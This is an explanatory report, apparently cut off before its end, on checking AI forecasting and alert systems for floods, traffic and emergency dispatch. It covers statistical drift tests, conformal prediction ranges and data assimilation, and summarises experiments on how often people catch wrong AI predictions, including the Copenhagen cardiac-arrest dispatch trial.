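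A lower *h* gives a faster alarm but also more false ones, because a short run of bad luck is then enough to reach it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, gives an approximation for both quantities. For one sum with *k* = 0.5 and a check every hour, it works out as follows:

| *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a bias of one standard deviation |
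|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 days | 6.4 hours |
| 4 | 14 days | 8.3 hours |
| 5 | 39 days | 10.3 hours |

A better test would not remove this trade-off. Halme and Koivunen cite a proof by George Moustakides that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that errors are independent and that their distribution is known both before and after the change. They also give a formula for when false alarms are far apart, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. By this formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five checks to the time needed to detect a bias of one standard deviation, and about 18 for a bias half that size. An agency that wants to detect small biases must therefore accept either frequent false alarms or a long delay.

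The single-error rule is still useful because it catches large, sudden errors faster than a cumulative sum. In the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it takes an average of 1.2 checks to find a sudden error of four standard deviations, compared with two for a two-sided cumulative sum with *h* = 5. For a bias of one standard deviation, the single-error rule takes 44 checks and the cumulative sum about 10, so operators often run both. The chapter also describes restarting the sum at half of *h* instead of zero after a repair, to watch the model more closely. If the repair has not worked, this cuts the average detection time from 10.4 checks to 6.35. It shortens the interval between false alarms only from 465 checks to 430.

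Recent tests on AI models show the same pattern. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced artificial shifts into the data of clinical risk models and ran a cumulative-sum test 48 times at each of several thresholds. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also raised the average delay from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows and reduced the shifts detected from 41 to 38. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied the test to language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. At the same false-alarm rate, adding up a warning score detected the problem 4.5 tokens (words or parts of words) sooner than waiting for one high score.

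The usual tables assume that errors are independent, but if a traffic model underestimates a queue at 5:00, it will probably do so again at 5:05. In an example from Bourazas, a test that should raise a false alarm every 200 checks raises one every 38 when the correlation between successive errors is 0.5. With checks every five minutes, that is a false alarm about every three hours instead of every 17. The standard remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and test the difference between the actual and predicted errors. But this makes a real bias harder to detect, because at a correlation of 0.5 the prediction removes half of any lasting error.

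*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also avoids assuming a specific error distribution when detecting changes. It distinguishes a long average time between false alarms from a low probability of ever raising one. Keeping that probability low is the stricter requirement, and methods that do so often take longer to detect a real change.

### Widening the range after an error

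Some systems forecast a range instead of a single value. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of the range from past errors. For a 90% range, the system finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed, then extends the range by that amount above and below the new forecast. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) applies a version of this method to AI-made maps of flash-flood risk in Himachal Pradesh, India. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the width, and a new dam or a change in the climate could make them differ.

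Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome instead:

*α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error)*

Here α is the share of outcomes that the operator will accept outside the range, α(t) is the current setting, and the error is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how much each outcome changes the setting. With α = 0.1, a current setting of 0.1 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, an outcome outside the range lowers the setting to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1), or 0.0955, which makes the next range a little wider. An outcome inside the range raises the setting to 0.1005, which makes the next range a little narrower. One outcome outside the range therefore lowers the setting as much as nine outcomes inside raise it.

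Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of outcomes outside the range approaches α however the data behave. If the setting falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome must fall inside and the setting rises again. If it goes above one, the range is empty and the setting must fall. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each step moves it by γ(α − error), the total of those differences is also limited. After *T* forecasts that start from α(1) = α = 0.1,

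*|share outside the range − α| ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT)*

With γ = 0.005, this is 181/*T*, so it takes 3,620 forecasts to guarantee being within five percentage points of the target. That is about 13 days for a traffic centre that forecasts every five minutes and about ten years for an agency that forecasts a river once a day.

This average guarantees nothing about the next flood. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 daily forecasts, ten of them before floods. If 100 outcomes fall outside their predicted ranges, the coverage is 90%, even if those 100 include all ten floods. A system could also meet the target by giving an infinitely wide range for nine of every ten forecasts and an empty range for the tenth.

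*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst coverage in any stretch of 100 or 250 forecasts, and an interval score that penalises width. For a 90% range, this score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The river town's first forecast implies a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.8 m. If the water peaks at 3.0 m, that range scores 1.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.6, worse than the 4 for a vague range of 0 to 4 m. If it peaks at 2.2 m, the narrow range scores 1.6 and the vague one still scores 4.

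Holding the average too close to its target can also do harm. Even with perfect 90% ranges, the number of outcomes outside them varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 in 10,000 forecasts. A rule that keeps the count steadier than this must sometimes change a range that was already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that such a rule makes the coverage at any moment fluctuate even when conditions are stable. The paper's alternative uses ordinary conformal ranges and intervenes only when the count is about to leave a permitted band. If the band widens at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, the long-run guarantee does not slow the method's learning in stable conditions.

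Widening the range also leaves the forecast itself unchanged. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) compared methods on three synthetic data sets and four real data streams, and found that when conditions drifted, updating the forecasting model as well as the range gave a substantially better balance of coverage and width. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that also revises past predictions as new data arrive, so that old errors reflect the current model. In one synthetic test with an abrupt change and a 90% target, its ranges covered 90.5% of outcomes with an average width of 2.9. Four methods that did not revise past predictions covered 91% to 96%, with widths of 3.9 to 6.3.

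Very high confidence is harder, because conformal prediction cannot give a finite 99.99% range from fewer than 9,999 past errors, or about 27 years of daily data. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) extrapolate from the largest errors using extreme value statistics, which deals with events beyond the existing record. They applied this to several AI and statistical models of the river Aare at Bern, using ten years of data to set upper limits and 38 to test them. At 99.99% confidence, the river should exceed the limit on about 1.4 days in 38 years. Standard conformal prediction gave infinite limits, while the new method gave finite ones that the river exceeded no more often than the target allowed. But they excluded all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the record, so the test does not show how well the method would work after such a shift.

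### Correcting tonight's forecast

Scores and cumulative sums improve later forecasts. Data assimilation can correct the one that the duty officer is using tonight. The first forecast in the river town was a peak of 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, which is a variance of 0.25. The upstream gauge then implied a peak of 3.0 m. Suppose that estimate has a variance of 0.05, including the uncertainty in converting an upstream level into a peak at the town. The weight on the gauge is

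*weight = forecast variance / (forecast variance + gauge variance) = 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83*

The new forecast is 2.83 m, which is 83% of the way from the old forecast to the gauge estimate. Its variance is (1 − 0.83) × 0.25, or about 0.042, so its standard deviation is 0.20 m. The town floods at 3.0 m, which is now 0.8 standard deviations above the forecast. The probability of a flood therefore rises from about 2% to about 21%, above the officer's 10% threshold for evacuating.

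This result depends on accurate variances. If the model's stated standard deviation had been 0.2 m instead of 0.5 m, the gauge would have had a weight of 0.44, the new forecast would have been 2.44 m, and the probability of a flood would have stayed near 0.01%. An overconfident model can therefore keep the sirens off even when the gauge is right. The officer can check for overconfidence by comparing the gap between forecast and reading with its expected size. A gap of 1 m is 1.8 standard deviations if the model's stated error is 0.5 m, but 3.3 if it is 0.2 m. The larger value suggests that the model is overconfident or the gauge is faulty. The gaps can also serve as the errors in a cumulative-sum test, so one reading can correct tonight's forecast and add to the evidence about the model.

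The formula also assumes that the errors in the forecast and the gauge estimate are independent. If the forecast has already used the same gauge reading, the calculation counts that reading twice and understates the uncertainty in its result.

For a whole river or fire, forecasters often run many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and use their spread as the forecast variance. The *ensemble Kalman filter* then corrects all the runs with each new measurement. openwfm's *DDDAS*, on a US wildfire simulation project, reports that with sparse temperature readings near the front of a simulated fire, the standard filter matched the truth at the sensors but not between them. An agency that checks its corrected forecast only at the sensors would miss such errors. Repeating the correction would eventually have made the filter break down, so the project developed a more stable version.

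The corrected runs must also finish in time to be useful. *A DDDAS framework for managing online transportation systems* (Pecher, 2018) feeds live data into traffic simulations and lets similar runs share common calculations, which saves time and memory without making the results less accurate.

### When outcomes arrive late

A traffic centre that forecasts an hour ahead every five minutes issues another 11 forecasts before it can check the first, and all of them may have the same fault. El Halabi and Brandt extend adaptive conformal inference to delayed outcomes. If each outcome arrives τ steps after its forecast, the method works like τ separate copies that take turns, and each copy updates only once every τ steps. This makes the upper bound on the long-run error τ times as large. With the traffic centre's delay of 12 steps, guaranteeing coverage within five percentage points of the target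 takes about 151 days instead of 13.

The effect of a delay in learning the outcome depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the errors' memory, which is the time their correlation takes to fall to about 37%. If the memory is 20 minutes and the delay is an hour, the ratio is 3 and only 5% of the correlation remains when the outcome arrives, so the last error barely helps predict the next one. If the memory is ten hours, about 90% remains and a late correction is still useful. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves persisted, but less well when only their size persisted or when conditions switched between distinct states.

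*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) describes a method that accepts outcomes up to a fixed number of rounds late and discards later ones. Allowing a longer delay weakens the guarantee in proportion. But if the limit is short in a disaster, reports from the worst-hit places may arrive too late, and discarding them would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

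Checking forecasts against the upstream gauge shortens the wait, but a model can predict the upstream level well and still be wrong about how much water reaches the town.

### When the action changes the outcome

Suppose an AI model predicts a queue, the road signs advise a detour, and enough drivers take it that no queue forms. The prediction is then logged as a false alarm. If the system lowers its forecasts in response, the signs stay blank the next day and the queue returns. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists this, along with delay and distortion, among the ways feedback from complex systems misleads.

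The effect can be large. If 80 of 100 warnings would have been correct had nobody reacted, but detours prevent half of those 80 queues, only 40 warnings are recorded as correct, and the measured positive predictive value is 40% instead of 80%.

One remedy is to check predictions against a quantity that the action cannot change. An evacuation does not affect the river, so a flood agency should score its forecasts against the water level rather than the number of people hurt. If the agency also opens a storage basin or builds a sandbag wall, those actions change the level at the town, so it can instead compare its inflow forecast with measurements taken upstream of the basin.

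Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each action, such as the queue with the signs lit and the queue with the signs blank, and to score only the forecast for the action taken. To check the other forecast, the traffic centre has to leave the signs blank on some randomly chosen occasions. If it did so for ten of the 100 warnings, it would expect eight queues. But with eight queues in ten trials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the centre would need many more trials. Drivers may tolerate an occasional queue, but no flood agency could leave residents in danger at random to test its forecasts.

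An open-loop test runs a system on live data and records its decisions without carrying them out, so the system's own actions don't affect the outcomes. A traffic centre can use one to check the queue forecasts before launch, but the test does not show how many drivers will follow the signs, which the centre also needs to know.

### When nobody records the outcome

An ambulance service learns most about the calls to which it sends a crew for a suspected cardiac arrest. Suppose an AI model flags 100 of 1,000 calls and the crews confirm an arrest in 60. The service then knows of 60 hits and 40 false alarms, but if nobody follows up the other 900 calls, it doesn't know how many arrests the model missed. A program that counts a missing report as a correct prediction will then become more and more confident.

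The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged calls. Suppose the service looks up the hospital records for 90 of the 900 and finds two arrests. Each sampled call represents ten unflagged calls, so the estimate is 20 misses and a hit rate of 60 out of 80, or 75%. With only two arrests in the sample, the true number of misses could plausibly be between about 2 and 70, for a hit rate between 46% and 96%. The service can use its effort better by sampling uncertain calls more heavily, as long as it records each call's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

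*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) develops a method for systems that see an outcome only when they request it. The method can also handle outcomes that arrive late, by running one copy of itself for each round of delay. By the paper's formula, a delay of eight rounds doubles the limit on the extra loss from having to learn.

Incident databases have a similar gap. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, points out that they contain only events visible enough for someone to report. He proposes also recording routine cases, including every expert override of an AI system, and having a language model score how well each recommendation fits the evidence and the applicable policy. These records would be available much sooner than most outcomes. But an override shows only that the expert disagreed, and studies have yet to test whether the scores predict harm.

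### When the sensor is wrong

All these methods assume that the measurement is roughly correct. Suppose the upstream gauge sticks at a level that implies a peak of 2.0 m. Data assimilation will reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 m to 0.2 m, as if the reading had confirmed the first forecast. The calculated probability of a flood falls from 2.3% to less than one in a million while the river rises. If the gauge instead jumps to a level that implies a peak of 4.0 m, the calculated probability is above 99.9% and the town may evacuate unnecessarily.

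Many systems guard against such jumps by rejecting measurements too far from the forecast. A peak of 4.0 m would be 3.7 standard deviations from what the officer expected, so a limit of three would exclude it. But a real flood that the model had completely missed would look the same, so a system that silently discards the reading is most likely to fail when the model is most wrong. It is safer to hold the reading back briefly and ask for a second measurement, from another gauge or from a person who can look at the river, although this uses up some of the lead time. A rejection limit does not help with a stuck gauge, so the system also needs a separate check for readings that stay constant while rain falls or neighbouring gauges rise.

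More gauges make it easier to distinguish a broken sensor from a broken model, because a fault in one sensor should not affect its neighbours, but they also produce more false alarms. With *h* = 4 and hourly checks, one cumulative sum raises a false alarm about every 14 days, but 100 independent ones together raise one every three and a half hours. The agency would have to raise *h* to about 8.6 to get the whole network back to one false alarm every 14 days. Detecting a one-standard-deviation bias at a single gauge would then take about 17 hours instead of eight. Halme and Koivunen review methods that combine evidence across streams, which can shorten this delay when a change affects several gauges at once.

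### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had few of these problems, but its operators still corrected it too seldom. The automated statistical model, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits due to flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figure for the same quantity one to two weeks later, so the operators could soon compare every estimate with an outcome.

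Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google recalibrated the model, and it did better in the second wave. In the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated flu visits and put the peak three weeks late, and Google recalibrated it again for the next season. Google made these major revisions only after conspicuous failures.

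Google's flu estimates were at one point more than double the CDC's figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argue in that paper that continually recalibrating the estimates and combining them with the CDC's slightly older data would have substantially improved on either source alone. For example, if Google's estimate for two weeks ago was 6% and the CDC has since published 3%, a user could crudely correct this week's estimate by halving it. This fails if the ratio between the two figures changes quickly, but it removes an error that lasts for months. Outside forecasters did combine the two sources. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google's estimates only for the latest few weeks, when the CDC's data were missing or still subject to large revisions.

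Google ended the public service in 2015 without giving a reason. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that its bad reputation is largely undeserved, because the best-known criticism followed one anomalous season with much larger errors than before. A running check is designed to detect such errors. If the estimates had been 1.5 standard deviations too high every week, a cumulative-sum test with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4 would have raised an alarm at the fifth comparison, which is six or seven weeks after the errors began, given the CDC's delay.

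## Controlled experiments: whether people catch a wrong prediction

A running check can detect that a model has started to go wrong, but in many control rooms a person still has to decide whether to believe each prediction. Researchers measure how well people do this by mixing wrong predictions with right ones. They need to record both how often people accept correct predictions and how often they reject wrong ones, because someone who rejects every prediction will catch every error but get no help from the system.

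### Feedback about earlier predictions

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need to see outcomes to recognise a bad adviser. In their largest reported experiment, 420 psychology students answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. A chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then advised each student on five of the questions, arguing for whichever answer the researchers had told it to. On the first four, it was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, it always argued for the wrong answer.

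About half of the students saw the correct answer after each round. Some students received a one-line message with the chatbot's answer instead of a conversation. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer in the fifth round.

| | After four correct answers from the chatbot | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
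| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times about as often as one that had been right four times (48% and 38%, a gap that could easily be chance). With feedback, they followed the bad one much less. But feedback also made them more likely to follow a chatbot with a good record when it was wrong. After four correct answers, the chatbot talked 67% of students out of a correct answer if they had seen that its earlier advice was good, and only 38% if they had not. A duty officer whose flood model has done well for years is in a similar position when the model misses a flood.

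The one-line message resembles a control-room alert more than a chatbot instructed to persuade does, and students followed the message less often than the chatbot. The figures from the chatbot conversations are therefore probably too high for most decision support systems, although feedback had an effect in the same direction in both formats.

In an earlier experiment in the series, 123 students all received feedback. When the always-wrong chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first round, but only 35% in the fourth as they learned. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the same chatbot persuaded 61%. The advice in that round was correct for about half of the students. Across all groups, they accepted 76% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They could not tell correct advice from wrong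 advice on questions they knew little about. In the last experiment, people followed the chatbot's advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time.

People can also notice that a system makes mistakes and keep following it. In a version of the experiment without feedback, 128 students rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one, but the two were about equally persuasive in the final round (89% and 90%).

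*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) looks more closely at how such beliefs change. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people completed ten trials of each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate did not change after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

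Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier trials. By Bayes' rule, one more success should raise the estimate to 9/11, or 82%, and one failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. Few people will move a slider by two points. On average, participants moved it about half as far as this kind of calculation implies, but when they did move it, they moved it nearly as far as the calculation implies. Those who never moved it in 30 trials ended up an average of 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the rest.

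Biswas and colleagues cannot tell from their results whether a changed belief leads to a changed decision. They report that people changed their estimates after 33% of the trials in which they had worked without the AI and 30% of those in which they had used it, but these figures relate each change to the decision made before it. To find out whether the change affects later decisions, researchers would have to track each person's error, new estimate and next choice.

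### Time pressure and higher stakes

Emergency staff seldom have long to think about a prediction. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how a few extra seconds affect people's use of one. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether school students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice cases with the correct answers, each worker judged 36 cases with help from a simple statistical model, which the researchers described as 85% accurate. In eight of these cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case.

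Workers disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time with a 10-second limit and 67% with a 25-second limit. On the other 28 cases they disagreed about 10% of the time at every time limit, so the extra seconds helped them find errors without making them more suspicious in general. The fitted increase is about one percentage point per second, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8, so 15 more seconds could add anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

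The planted errors were probably easier to spot than real ones. When researchers reverse a correct prediction, the evidence tends to point against the answer on the screen, but a model's own errors often come from cases in which the evidence misleads people too. Only 58.3% of the 36 predictions were correct, so the model had also made seven errors of its own among the 28 predictions that weren't reversed. Workers rejected about three of those 28. Even if all three were errors, workers accepted roughly 60% of the model's own errors.

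In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues rationed workers' limited time, allowing 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, which would leave the least time to catch high-confidence errors. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. Workers who also saw the model's confidence were better at rejecting wrong low-confidence predictions.

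Rastogi and colleagues explain their results by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. If they are right, it should matter whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, and there is some evidence that it does. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer. Extra time made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both studies, people in a hurry stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

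Asking for the person's answer first also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared this order with showing the AI's recommendation first, in a task where participants who were not medical experts chose medications. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, people under time pressure responded faster and about as accurately when the AI's recommendation came first.

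Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check AI predictions more carefully when more depends on the answer. The study asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in images of computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then the same images with an AI image classifier that was right on 28 and wrong on 12. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, needed higher accuracy to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

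The high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes on the images that the AI had got wrong. Johnson also looked at cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first diagnosis:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct diagnosis against wrong advice (median) | 42% | 33% |
| Gave up a wrong diagnosis for correct advice (median) | 61% | 67% |

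Neither difference is statistically significant, though the one for wrong advice comes close (P = .054). Wanting the high-stakes bonus does not explain the result, because copying the AI on every image would have scored 70% and the bonus started at 75%.

Johnson concludes that under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but the paper's estimates support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer was associated with about three times the odds (an odds ratio of 3.09) of keeping a correct diagnosis against wrong advice. For the high-stakes group, the model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives about 1, so longer thought made almost no difference there. Participants also chose how long to take, so they may have spent longest on the images that confused them most.

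### Probabilities, explanations and answering first

Designers often hope that showing an explanation with the AI's answer will help people notice errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays. Each participant had ten problems, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

In one study, 80 people answered questions from the US law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT-5. Each group had 20 people. A participant "recovered" if they rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

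| Display | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations came out best on both measures. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of its errors.

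The result was different in a study of visual puzzles, in which 100 participants in five groups had to find the missing panel in a pattern. They scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help. Those who saw the AI's explanation accepted 84.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The differences between displays just missed statistical significance for recovery (P = .055) and were well short of it for acceptance. The two displays also used different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

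The contrast may arise because readers can check a written argument against a written question, but a fluent paragraph about a visual pattern is harder to check than the pattern itself. If so, a flood forecast would help the duty officer more if it named the gauges and rainfall totals behind it, which the officer can look up, than if it explained in general terms why the risk is high.

Explanations can also make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed with the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. An agency that judged a new display by asking operators how confident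 they felt would have credited the explanation for the improvement instead of the answer.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system had accepted its own answer whenever its top probability was clearly ahead and left the other puzzles to the participant. This rule resembles learning to defer, but they calculated its accuracy afterwards from the same people's answers, and nobody worked under it.

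Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the AI's recommendation, either by delaying it or by asking them for a provisional answer first. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which this made people accept less AI advice, both correct and incorrect, and in which users found such systems less useful.

Whether cognitive forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and cognitive forcing lowers acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points. The operator then catches one more error but rejects nine more correct recommendations, which is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more than nine times as much harm as a rejected correct recommendation. If the system is right in only 50 of 100 cases, the operator catches five more errors and rejects five more correct recommendations.

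### Emergency clinicians and pathologists

Most of these participants were new to their task, but Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians with training in trauma care, mainly surgeons and emergency doctors, and analysed the decisions of 34. Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, the clinician heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

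The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. In three cases the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's condition as the report went on. In the remaining six, the display also gave two recommendations at the end, and three of these 12 recommendations were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI, while the summary alone made no clear difference.

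The recommendations rarely changed a clinician's mind. In 66 decisions, clinicians had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared in time for them to respond. They corrected 15. In 31 decisions, they had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they abandoned only two. In 12 other decisions, they gave their first answer after a wrong recommendation appeared, and they followed it in six. Deciding first seems to have protected clinicians from most of the wrong advice, but they also left most of their own errors uncorrected.

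In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, the clinician had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. An earlier recommendation would be based on less information, and the clinician would be more likely to anchor on it.

Clinicians without AI support were right only about 55% of the time, because the researchers chose difficult cases. Recommendations would probably help less in typical cases, where clinicians are more likely to be right without them.

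*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with an estimate from an AI image model. For half of the images they had only ten seconds. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

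For some genetic tests, what matters is whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. As with the frost forecasts for growers, a better average did not lead to better decisions, and the AI did slightly more harm than good at this threshold. Of 560 assisted estimates, 29 moved to the right side of the threshold after correct advice, and 38 moved to the wrong side after incorrect advice.

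Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases out of 560 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among the cases in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct estimate. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so the pathologists might have made some of the 38 changes on a second look even without its advice.

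There were 19 such errors with the time limit and 19 without it. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, though 19 cases are too few to be sure. The pathologists also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had only ten seconds. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, they averaged 0.54 with the limit and 0.48 without it. The more experienced pathologists moved less.

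### The Copenhagen dispatch trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested AI alerts on real calls from September 2018 to December 2019 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). An AI model listened to each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician.

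The service received 226,130 calls during the trial. Its servers were too small, so the model processed only 169,049 of them. It flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of these were eligible for the trial. A program randomly showed the dispatcher the alert in 2,581 calls and hid it in 2,661. The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls, nearly all of them because the Danish cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest, which left 654 calls.

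| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15), and the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten points, because the model had outperformed dispatchers by that much in an earlier study. That gain was impossible in this trial because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without an alert.

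Their rate was so high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier to recognise. Of all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the model 85.0%. Because the trial excluded the arrests that the model missed, it cannot show whether dispatchers took the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest, which would be an error of omission.

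The model also detected arrests sooner than dispatchers did, but showing them the alert saved almost no time. Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and dispatchers in the other group recognised it about 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared.

Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, largely because fewer than 1% of calls were about cardiac arrests, while 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions were correct. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert in both groups would have found 54 more arrests and added 1,519 urgent ambulance dispatches (2.7% more), or about 28 for each additional arrest found. A service with ambulances to spare might well accept this, since recognising an arrest lets the caller start CPR at once. The dispatchers could not easily make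 that judgement during a call. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training on how to respond to the alerts.

Because the researchers removed the false alerts after randomisation, the main result measures how much correct help dispatchers missed, not how much they over-relied on the alerts. The trial could have measured over-reliance too, because dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts while another 2,161 stayed hidden. Sending more emergency vehicles when the false alerts were shown would indicate that the alerts had misled dispatchers. However, the paper reports the response to false alerts only for the two groups combined.

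The Copenhagen study appears to be the only randomised trial of such alerts so far. A newer model might raise fewer false alarms and get more attention from dispatchers, but this would have to be tested with them. UC San Diego's more recent *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* compares CPR instructions from an AI system with those from dispatchers, based on 12 real emergency calls. It assesses the quality of the instructions, but not whether a dispatcher or a frightened caller would notice a wrong one.

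### Rare errors on a long shift

In the Rastogi, Cohen, Johnson and Mastrianni experiments, the system was wrong in 25% to 42% of cases. Researchers need this many errors because they have each participant for only a short time, which averaged 27 minutes for Rastogi's workers. A control-room system that failed this often would soon be taken out of use, and an operator who sees an error every few minutes has good reason to keep checking.

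A high error rate also makes human checking look more useful. For a system that is right a share *a* of the time,

*final accuracy = a × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected*

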